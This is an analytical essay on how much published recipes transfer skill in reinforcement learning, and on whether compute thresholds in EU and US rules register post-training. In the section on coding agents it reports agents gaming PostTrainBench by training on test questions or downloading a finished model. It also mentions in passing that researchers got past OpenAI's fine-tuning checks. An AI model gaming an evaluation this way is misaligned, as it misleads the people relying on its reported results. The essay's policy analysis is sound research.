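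Some of the gaps were deliberate. Several scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so his study measures a mixture of skill and secrecy. It also doesn't show how much of the skill someone could have written down. Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes both knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can. The length of a lead, for example, is the first kind, because it is easy to state once someone knows that it matters. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could help other laboratories reproduce results.

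MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, much of the skill would die out, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up in 1942, provided for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because engineering tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. Soviet designers still needed four years to copy the American bomb after the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed description of it in 1945. Pakistan reportedly obtained a proven Chinese design and took several years to master it.

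These histories are weaker evidence than they first appear. The Soviet Union and Pakistan had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so the years they took don't measure design skill alone. The study also relied on interviews with nearly fifty current or former members of American weapons laboratories. Some of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the value of experience. MacKenzie acknowledges this but notes that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

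### When the argument holds

Some people conclude from these studies that publishing a recipe does not pass on the ability to carry it out. The critics who thought the US biosecurity board had exaggerated the danger of the H5N1 papers reasoned this way. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, argues more cautiously that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a nuclear weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Governments can use that time to respond.

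The time gained depends on what the recipient already knows. MacKenzie points out that engineers can learn much of what a bomb designer needs to know by working in the nuclear power industry or making armour-piercing weapons. It also depends on how quickly people can learn from mistakes. A laboratory loses some weeks when a laser fails, but may lose a year's work when a bomb test fails.

The barrier also shrinks when a company turns the skill into a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it.

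The argument is strongest when the recipient needs a result as good as the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi found nothing to rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. A criminal group likewise doesn't need the best hacking agent if a worse one can break into a poorly defended hospital.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's result

Reinforcement learning offers a fairly direct test of how much a published recipe leaves out. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its account of how it trained R1. Two months later, in *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and two universities described their attempt to get similar results. They started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that DeepSeek had also trained with its method. DeepSeek's version scored 47 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while theirs scored only 30 when trained with a plain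 implementation of GRPO, DeepSeek's published algorithm.

The team then added one fix after another:

| Version | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Attempts that hit the length limit left out of the update | 36 |
| Unlikely tokens allowed to gain probability faster | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long attempts | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
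| Problems with all-right or all-wrong attempts replaced | 50 |

Two of the fixes concern length. By default, the reward program punished any attempt that ran out of space, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, which gave the model misleading feedback. The team first ignored these attempts, then later introduced a penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to 1 point at 20,480.

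The second fix changed a limit on how far one round of updates should raise a token's probability. The usual limit is 20% above the old value, which lets a token at 90% rise almost freely but keeps one at 1% from going above 1.2%. The model soon stopped trying unusual steps, and its attempts at some problems became nearly identical. The team raised the limit to 28%. A token that gained the maximum ten rounds in a row would then go from 1% to about 12%, instead of about 6%.

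Plain GRPO also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt, and long stretches of gibberish receive almost no penalty. Giving every token equal weight added only one point but made training more stable.

The largest gain came from the last fix, which filters out uninformative problems, as Olmo 3's developers do. These problems become more common as the model improves, so the team kept generating attempts until it had filled each batch with problems on which the model's attempts had mixed results.

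Even the answer key needed work, because a program that checks whether a model has found 11 − 2√6 must recognise every way of writing it. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite such questions so that the answer was a whole number, in this case 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The 17-point shortfall supports the view that a published recipe leaves a lot out. The team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details, and noted that other groups had had similar trouble. But most of the missing knowledge could be written down. Each fix takes a sentence or two to explain, and the team published all of them with its code and data. The gaps in DeepSeek's paper held up a well-equipped team for about two months, and anyone who read the second paper for much less time.

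The recipe also conveyed more than the shortfall suggests. The base model started near zero, and plain GRPO alone raised it to 60% of the final score. Someone who wanted a useful model but didn't need to match DeepSeek might have stopped there.

The paper is less good at conveying how to find the next fault. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over a run, and that changes they had good reason to think would help often did not work as expected. They watched the length of the model's answers and the variety of its word choices for signs of trouble, because a rising reward on the training problems was often a poor guide to performance on new ones. A newcomer can plot the same graphs but may not know which dips to worry about. Collins describes similar expertise at the Canadian laser laboratory, where someone with long experience realised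 that another group's success depended on a property of its transformer that everyone else thought insignificant.

### What only expensive runs reveal

Some faults appear only after a run has used a lot of computing power. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared training choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems. The comparison took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on a cluster of 512 of the chips they used. They call the existing method of scaling up reinforcement learning "more art than science".

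They describe the progress of a run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the model's starting success rate, and R(C) is its success rate after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

The curve helps explain why a small laboratory can choose the wrong recipe. Suppose two recipes both start from zero with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 but needs 3,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 0.25 to 0.15, so a laboratory that could run only this short test would pick it. After 30,000 hours, however, the second leads by about 0.55 to 0.48.

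One of their findings closely resembles the overlong lead in the laser. Developers usually generate attempts with one piece of software and calculate updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The equations assume that both probabilities come from the same model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who programmed the published equations correctly could lose those nine points without seeing any error.

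Khatri and colleagues also ended their first experiments at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. Researchers who have never done a longer run have had no chance to learn how to fix one that becomes unstable. Learning this skill requires access to enough chips, so chip controls may slow its spread as well as the training itself.

But the study also turned some of this skill into a procedure. A developer can fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, and the team's forecasts for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours were close to the actual results. The team also published a combined recipe, ScaleRL, with a higher ceiling than the DAPO recipe, which was then seven months old. In its experiments, changes such as length penalties and token weighting mostly affected how fast a model learned and had little effect on its ceiling. Some of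 the gains in the ByteDance team's table may therefore have been gains in speed.

Neither study trained agents. An attempt at a mathematics problem is a single piece of text, but a model that repairs the calendar bug also depends on a container, a command line and a test script. If the container crashes, the attempt scores 0 even if the repair was correct, which gives the model a wrong training signal, just as penalizing it for running out of space does. Salesforce's success rate on bug repair ended well below its peak, which is consistent with long agent runs being hard to keep stable. Agent training probably needs more tacit knowledge than mathematics does, but a reproduction as carefully documented as the ByteDance team's would be much better evidence than one declining curve.

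### Skill built into software

The ByteDance team built its system on verl, an open training framework, and released its code. The code replaces useless problems and applies the gradual length penalty, so anyone can run it without understanding either technique, much as a laboratory that buys a PCR machine no longer needs a technician with exceptional manual skill.

Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that equipment doesn't replace skill. According to MacKenzie, Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, a press suited to making explosive lenses, and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and collected much published research. By 1991 it still had no bomb, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

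Software is easier to transfer than a furnace because the recipient can copy it exactly and run it on the same data. The mismatch that Khatri and colleagues corrected shows that two programs can still produce different results for the same model, but a framework's maintainers can fix such a fault once for all its users. Shared environments help in a similar way, because a team that downloads one of Prime Intellect's ready-made containers doesn't have to learn how to install the software project inside it. A framework helps less with a new kind of task, because its maintainers can't have tested a reward that someone else has just invented.

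A paid service that runs the training could take over even more of the work. The customer would supply the tasks and the reward code, and the provider's engineers would choose the settings and watch for problems. Without data on what inexperienced customers achieve, it is hard to judge how much skill this would replace. The provider knows who its customers are and can refuse them, which helps regulators, but researchers have got past OpenAI's checks on its fine-tuning service.

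### Coding agents that train other models

Coding agents may lower the barrier further, because they can write the training code, start the run and read the logs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank et al., 2026) tested how well they do this. Each agent receives a base model, which has had only pretraining, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to find data, choose a method and train the model to do better on a given benchmark. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

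By November the agents were doing much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for several of them on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba:

| Who trained the model | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | Tool calls (BFCL) | Weighted average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the base model) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 37.2 | 47.0 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 28.5 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
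| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 13.6 | 93.5 | 36.5 |
| Alibaba's own staff | 49.2 | 84.0 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version, which it beat on tool calls. The March average covers more than one base model, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. The comparison with Alibaba's model also favours the agents, because they train for one benchmark at a time, whereas Alibaba built a single model for general use.

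Kimi K3 almost matched Opus 4.8 on average. Anthropic can stop a customer from using Opus to train a hacking model, but nobody can withdraw K3's weights. K3's results were very uneven, though. The model it trained still scored zero on tool calls, the test closest to agent work, and K3's user would have needed to notice this and know what to do about it.

Developers are also working on agents that are better at training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems, including *AutoTrainess*, which gives the agent separate workflows for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. RSI-Dojo itself produces training tasks on a large scale so that a model can practise the job and absorb the skill into its weights. If this works well, it undermines the assumption behind both classic studies that tacit knowledge stays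 with the people who have it, because anyone can copy a skill stored in open weights without a visit or a telephone call.

However, PostTrainBench leaves out the hardest part of the work. It gives an agent ten hours on one chip, less than 1/300 of the 3,500 GPU-hours after which some of Khatri and colleagues' runs became unstable. An agent could get a perfect score without ever keeping a long run stable or building an environment for a new kind of task.

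Agents also cheat. Rank and colleagues caught some training on the test questions and others downloading a finished model instead of training their own. An experienced engineer would probably notice, but a beginner who relied entirely on the agent might accept a high score and end up with a model that fails on real work.

### Whom the barrier still slows

Gaps in a published recipe delay leading laboratories only a little, because they have experienced staff and enough chips to find the missing details, as the ByteDance team did. A funded start-up or university group that wants to train a model on mathematics or ordinary coding can now find many of the fixes in public frameworks, and its main obstacle is likely to be the cost of computing.

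It is harder to judge how much a lack of practical skill would hinder a criminal group with good programmers. The group could use the same frameworks to train a hacking agent, and experience with ordinary bug repair would help, just as work on nuclear reactors helps a bomb designer. But it would have to build its own break-in tasks, work out why its model was cheating, and keep a long training run going without advice from anyone who had done it before. The barrier probably remains highest at these steps. It would fall if someone published a working set of such tasks with notes on what went wrong, so withholding the notes may be as useful as withholding the tasks. A lone amateur faces the same problems with far fewer chips, although a coding agent could already help with a small fine-tuning job.

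These judgements rest on experiments on mathematics, with short runs and small models. A better test would give the same public code, environments and chips to an experienced team and to programmers who had never trained an agent, and compare how long each group took, with and without help from a coding agent. Records of failure would also help, but people rarely publish them. One British group told Collins that it had built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser. The copy didn't work, nobody in the group could explain why, and they gave up.

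## Whether compute thresholds register reinforcement learning

A team with published methods and a good set of tasks can train an open model to be much better at one kind of work. Laws that set thresholds for training compute may miss this training, because legislators chose the thresholds when developers used nearly all their compute for pretraining. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Some developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did then.

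### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend these thresholds but admit that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks, but these are all loose correlations.

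They prefer compute because the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can estimate a run's compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, so a regulator can demand better security while training is still under way. Tests of ability require a model that has already been at least partly trained. A developer might also adjust a benchmark score to avoid regulation without changing much else, whereas using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing its data or code. Finally, using more compute costs more money. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

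They would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although a large audience doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

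Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, but this advice has held up less well. They argued that research linking compute to ability was about pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute (and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model), and that a new count after every fine-tuning would burden many small firms. The burden is still a good reason, but fine-tuning no longer always uses little compute, and Khatri and colleagues have since fitted curves that predict the results of longer reinforcement learning runs. Heim and Koessler knew that training after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. They wanted regulators to allow for this when setting the threshold and to test the finished model.

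### R1-Zero against the legal lines

DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to estimate both stages of its training. The model began as the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was the product of pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an outside team that modified V3 would generally become the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train V3, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

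For the reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the hardware and the time: 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. The Commission accepts estimates based on hardware, using the formula

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. An H800 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. Utilisation has to come from elsewhere. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe two models that the information company Thomson Reuters built on open weights from Alibaba. On the smaller one they measured utilisation of 35% in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 56% in the second. At 35%, the R1-Zero run comes to

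C ≈ 512 × 712,800 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 4% of the pretraining compute, yet it made the model far better at competition mathematics. Training R1 itself took about 80 more hours on the same number of chips, bringing the total for both runs to a little over 5%.

| Line | Level | The R1-Zero run | A run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback for modifying an ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 4 times the line | 38 times the line |
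| One third of V3's pretraining | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12% of the line | 115% of the line |
| EU fallback for modifying a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4% of the line | 38% of the line |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, with pretraining included | 10²⁵ FLOP | 34% of the line | 45% of the line |
| California's law and China's draft catalogue, with pretraining included | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.4% of the line | 4.5% of the line |
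| US limit on access to chips | About 750 H100 chips at a time | 512 chips for 198 hours | 750 chips for 56 days |

An outside team that repeated the R1-Zero run on V3 would therefore stay far below the one-third threshold. It would cross a threshold only if it couldn't estimate V3's original compute and had to use the fallback for ordinary models. DeepSeek published V3's parameter and token counts, so the team could make that estimate quickly.

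If the run were ten times as large, its compute would almost equal the one-third threshold. It would exceed the threshold by 15% at 35% utilisation but fall just short at 30%. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in estimates, so two people estimating in good faith could disagree about whether the team had become a provider. Even then, the model's total compute would be less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a twentieth of California's threshold.

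The American limit caps the computing power that a data centre provides to restricted companies at any one time, not the operations they accumulate. It is expressed in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit of 12 million comes to about 750 chips, the figure in The Vanguard USA. A restricted company could rent that many and finish the R1-Zero run in under six days, or the tenfold version in eight weeks. The limit may still change. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster regard the threshold as a key issue for affected companies to raise.

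Based on a count of tokens, 35% utilisation seems too high. In the first 8,200 steps, the model made 512 attempts per step, each at most 32,768 tokens long. Even if every attempt had reached that length, generating and learning from them would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP, at 8 operations per parameter per token. This rule omits some work that grows with the length of an attempt, and later attempts could be twice as long, but most attempts were probably well short of the maximum. The true total may therefore be close to the lower EU fallback line, either above or below it.

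Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at a fifth of the pretraining compute. The chip-hours don't support a figure that high. Running all 512 chips at full 16-bit speed for the whole 198 hours would have supplied only 11% of the pretraining compute. Reaching a fifth would have required faster 8-bit arithmetic at nearly full speed.

### Growth since R1-Zero

A tenfold increase is quite plausible. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Starting from 4%, two tenfold increases would take reinforcement learning past pretraining. Reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing that fast afterwards, because a laboratory would soon run out of chips to move over from pretraining.

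Grok 4 may have reached that point. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for the model's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Ord puts the compute used after pretraining at about 10²⁶ FLOP. His figure is second-hand, from an article by Lambert, but if it is right, this stage alone used ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

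Other developers still do very little reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute used at each stage of training a small Italian model, and fine-tuning and alignment took 0.6% of the total.

| Date | Model | Compute after pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Probably under 10% of pretraining, for reasoning | Estimate by Epoch AI |
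| January 2025 | R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | About 4% of pretraining, for reinforcement learning | Chip-hours in *DeepSeek-R1*, at 35% utilisation |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | About equal to pretraining, for reinforcement learning | Second-hand, from Ord |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of pretraining cost, for all later stages | DeepSeek |
| March 2026 | EngGPT2 (Engineering Group) | 0.6% of the total, for fine-tuning and alignment | Ciarfaglia and colleagues |
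| August 2026 | Thomson-1.0-Large (Thomson Reuters) | 44% of the modification, for reinforcement learning | Stage totals in Chen and colleagues |

These figures don't form a single trend. DeepSeek's share more than doubled in about a year, but it remained far below the one reported for Grok 4 five months earlier. Thomson Reuters' 44% is a share of the compute the company added to Alibaba's model, so it would be much smaller as a share of all the compute behind the finished model. It still shows how the work of a modifier has changed, because Thomson Reuters, an information company rather than a frontier laboratory, used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, more than the estimate for R1-Zero. Published information is scarcest from the laboratories that probably do the most reinforcement learning.

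### What the Commission counts

The AI Act counts compute more broadly than Heim and Koessler recommended. Recital 111 includes compute used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission uses this cumulative count, which includes attempts the developer discards, to decide whether a model presents systemic risk.

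For ordinary models, the count covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so a borderline case could depend on whether the compute used to generate attempts qualifies. Excluding it would lower the total for the tenfold version of R1-Zero from 1.26 × 10²⁴ to about 0.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the one-third threshold. If the developer discarded half of the attempts, excluding generation would cut the total by 40% instead of a quarter.

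Using models to judge other models raises a similar problem. A script can't score many agent tasks, so another model has to score the attempts. In 2025, Epoch AI criticized compute rules for ignoring the compute that these reward models use. Chen and colleagues chose to count the 32 chips that scored attempts throughout their reinforcement learning, which account for about an eighth of that stage's compute. Recital 111 is broad enough to support their choice, though a modifier who wanted a lower total could argue that a judge's operations don't update any parameters of the model in training.

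Whether the compute used to make synthetic data counts toward a threshold depends on who made the data and whether they published it. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text generated by the stronger GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. The Commission's cumulative count covers private synthetic data, so a developer who pays for such text must include the compute used to generate it. A developer who downloads a public set of recorded attempts, as Prime Intellect did with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, apparently need not. Generated environments are harder to count. Moonshot used models to create tools, tasks and scoring rules for training Kimi K2, and Epoch AI doubts that present rules for counting operations fully capture this work.

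The one-third test has a further weakness when several teams modify a model in turn. Suppose seven teams each add 30% of V3's original compute, passing the weights from one to the next. The model's total compute is then 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's systemic-risk threshold, yet no team has used more than a third of the original compute. The Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights, so the total should include all seven contributions, but the last team may not know how much compute the first six used.

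Thomson Reuters' larger model shows how much depends on knowing the history of a model. The company used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in all, and Chen and colleagues compared this only with the systemic-risk line of 10²⁵. For a modifier, the first comparison should be with the original model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so the modification would exceed a third of its pretraining compute only if Alibaba had used fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens:

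D = 3 × (4.6 × 10²³) / (6 × 17 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹³

Ciarfaglia and colleagues say that the earlier Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.5 used at least as many, Thomson Reuters used at most 13% of the original compute, well below the threshold. If the company couldn't estimate the original compute, it would have to use the fallback threshold for ordinary models, and its compute was almost 14 times that.

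### How well anyone can measure it

Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is easy to measure fits pretraining, in which chips do much the same work for weeks. In reinforcement learning, chips often wait for a container to start or a slow attempt to finish. Chen and colleagues' utilisation figures of 35% and 56% have margins of 16.5 and 19.3 percentage points. Those margins put the large model's reinforcement learning, without the judges, at about 1.1 to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. They also took the utilisation figures from the small model instead of measuring the large one. If they had assumed 30% utilisation at every stage, their total for the whole project would have been less than half as large.

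Ciarfaglia and colleagues report chip utilisation of 21% in pretraining but well below 10% in fine-tuning and alignment. The R1-Zero run would cross the lower EU fallback line only if utilisation exceeded about 9%, so differences in engineering between teams could determine whether such a run crosses it. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the tokens it generates and trains on, because that record is better evidence than a guess at utilisation.

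Outsiders would struggle to check such a record. Heim and Koessler hope that cloud companies will confirm what their customers report, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder. A cloud company may be able to recognise a large pretraining run by its size and steady activity, but a model generating attempts at the calendar bug does much the same computation as a model answering customers. The company would know how many chip-hours it had sold, but not how many went into training.

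### What a total leaves out

Even if regulators could measure every operation perfectly, they would still have to decide whether an operation in reinforcement learning should count the same as one in pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same model. o1 received extra training that used less than a tenth of the pretraining compute, and it reasoned for longer before answering. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics. Epoch AI argues that the same amount of extra pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. However, its comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra training from that of longer reasoning, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute for either model.

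An operation of reinforcement learning may not always be worth more than one of pretraining. Ord observes that Grok 4's performance doesn't seem to have improved significantly despite about 10²⁶ FLOP of training after pretraining, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models. A long attempt at a software bug can use 33,000 tokens and yield a single score of 0 or 1, whereas in pretraining a model can learn from every token of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning could still be worth more in other cases if early gains take little compute and later ones take much more, which is the pattern in the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted. This makes it difficult to choose a fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

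Distillation can hide compute because most policies count the compute used to train the smaller "student" model but not the larger "teacher" it learns from. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. An agent developer could run compute-intensive reinforcement learning on several specialist models, then train a final model to imitate them, as DeepSeek did for V4. If a policy counted only the final model's training, it would miss most of the reinforcement learning.

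Users can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it think for longer or giving it tools. Ord cites research in which using ten times as much compute to answer a question matched the gain from three to ten times as much pretraining, up to a limit. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if someone ran it at 10,000 times the usual cost. That would be too expensive for most work but affordable for a few important tasks, such as finding one serious flaw in a bank's software. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared places a duty on this kind of use. The EU's code of practice partly addresses it by requiring developers of the most advanced models to account for it in their risk assessments.

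None of these critics wants to discard compute thresholds. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models that developers spend the most on, and Ord points out that those models also benefit from longer thinking. *Beyond Training* still treats the thresholds as a useful first screen. This defence is sound for the largest developers, because a laboratory that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning will exceed the EU's threshold whatever weight the regulator gives each stage. But smaller developers and outside modifiers can change what a model does without coming near a threshold.

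### Lower lines, separate lines and wider counts

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold for total compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says the European Commission can update the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without going through the full legislative process. But a lower threshold wouldn't distinguish models that have had agent training from those that haven't. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training R1-Zero brought the total to about 3.4 × 10²⁴, so practically any threshold that covered R1-Zero would also cover V3. A lower threshold would also affect developers with much less money. Thomson Reuters' final training run cost under $450,000 in chip time, although the company spent about $40 million on the whole project.

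Lowering the one-third line for modifiers would work a little better, because it would leave the original pretraining out of the comparison. A 3% line would include the R1-Zero run at 35% utilisation. But it would also include a hospital that trained a model on many medical notes, and it could miss a much smaller run aimed at hacking.

A separate compute threshold for reinforcement learning would at least measure the activity that worries people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. One, by Scher, would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of training after pretraining, as well as more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The R1-Zero run would exceed the post-pretraining limit at 35% utilisation but not at 27%. Thomson Reuters's reinforcement learning alone would be about twice that limit, for a model meant to help with law, tax and journalism. A ban at that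 level makes sense only as part of a plan to halt most advanced AI development, which is a much larger aim than keeping track of agent training.

The same threshold would be far more reasonable if crossing it only required a developer to notify a regulator. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements, and filling in a form is a small burden for a company that has just used 10²³ FLOP. The regulator would learn who was training agents on a large scale and could ask what for. The rule's definition would need to cover training a model to imitate specialist models trained elsewhere, or developers would have a reason to move the reinforcement learning into another model.

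The criminal group in the earlier examples would fall below a separate threshold at this level. Suppose the group trains a model with 12 billion active parameters on 300 break-in tasks for 60 rounds, and in each round the model attempts every task eight times, using 33,000 tokens per attempt. This would take about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of Scher's limit, and eight H100 chips at 35% utilisation would finish in about two days. The group might fail because of poor tasks or an unstable run, but nobody would detect it by counting operations. A threshold low enough to include the group would also cover an enormous amount of student research.

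A third approach is to give reinforcement learning more weight in the total:

C(weighted) = C(pretraining) + w × C(reinforcement learning)

With w = 9, the R1-Zero run would count for just over a third of V3's pretraining. Heim and Koessler consider a related measure, effective compute, a better guide to risk than raw operations but much harder to measure. Evidence from o1 and Grok 4 suggests that the right weight could vary greatly between models, or between the start and end of one run. A legislature that fixed w at 9 would write a rough guess into law, and developers would have good grounds to contest it.

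Wider cumulative counting deals better with deliberate evasion. If a developer had to count the compute used for its specialists, judges, generated environments and discarded attempts, it couldn't lower its total by moving work from one to another. The rule suits a company that controls and records the whole process, but it is less suited to outside modifiers, who can't report compute that earlier developers never disclosed. Applied without limit, it would also make thresholds meaningless for small models. A student project that learned from public transcripts of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have to count the whole amount, however weak the resulting model. The Commission's exclusion of public synthetic data avoids this problem, but lets a developer reduce its count by publishing the transcripts first.

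Ord and Epoch AI also suggest regulating the organisation instead of each model. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI development would have duties whether it used the money for pretraining, reinforcement learning or judges, and nobody would need to divide the operations between a teacher and its students. This would also help with models that a laboratory uses internally, since the EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. Like the revenue test in California's law, it would leave out the small teams that fine-tune open weights, so a regulator worried about them would need a way to test what their models can do.

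## What capability-based triggers would require

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once a model shows a stated ability, however little compute was used to train it. It suits small modifiers better than a compute threshold does because it is based on the ability people worry about. But somebody has to test the model, and legislators have to decide in advance which ability matters, how to measure it, who runs the test and when, and what follows if the model exceeds the limit.

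### A small security firm

Suppose a firm with twelve employees checks hospitals' software for flaws. It downloads an open model and trains it on tasks that require finding a flaw and proving it is real. If the training run is the same size as the criminal group's in the earlier example, it uses less than 2% of the compute set as the EU's lowest fallback threshold for modifiers. Renting the hardware costs about $1,100 at $3 per chip per hour. The firm means well, but someone who stole its model could use it against the same hospitals.

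A trigger could be based on the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in realistic software without human help. This is a better choice than "skill at cybersecurity", which also includes explaining a patch to a hospital manager. A regulator could measure the ability with a private set of vulnerable programs. It would have to fix the tools, the time and the number of attempts, because all of them affect the score.

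A limit on the score alone would treat some modifiers unfairly. Suppose the limit is 40%, and an open model already solves 42% of the programs. A clinic that trains it to summarise medical notes would exceed the limit without having made it any better at hacking. The rule for modifiers therefore needs two conditions:

S(modified) ≥ T and S(modified) − S(original) ≥ G

S is the share of programs the model solves, T is the limit and G is the smallest gain that counts. With T at 40% and G at 10 percentage points, the clinic is exempt, but the security firm is covered if its training raised S from 30% to 45%. Several teams could still split a large gain into small ones, so the regulator would have to measure gains against the model the original developer released.

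The test also has to be large enough. With 100 programs, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points at 95% confidence, so the firm could reasonably claim to be below the limit. With 400 programs, the margin is about 5 points.

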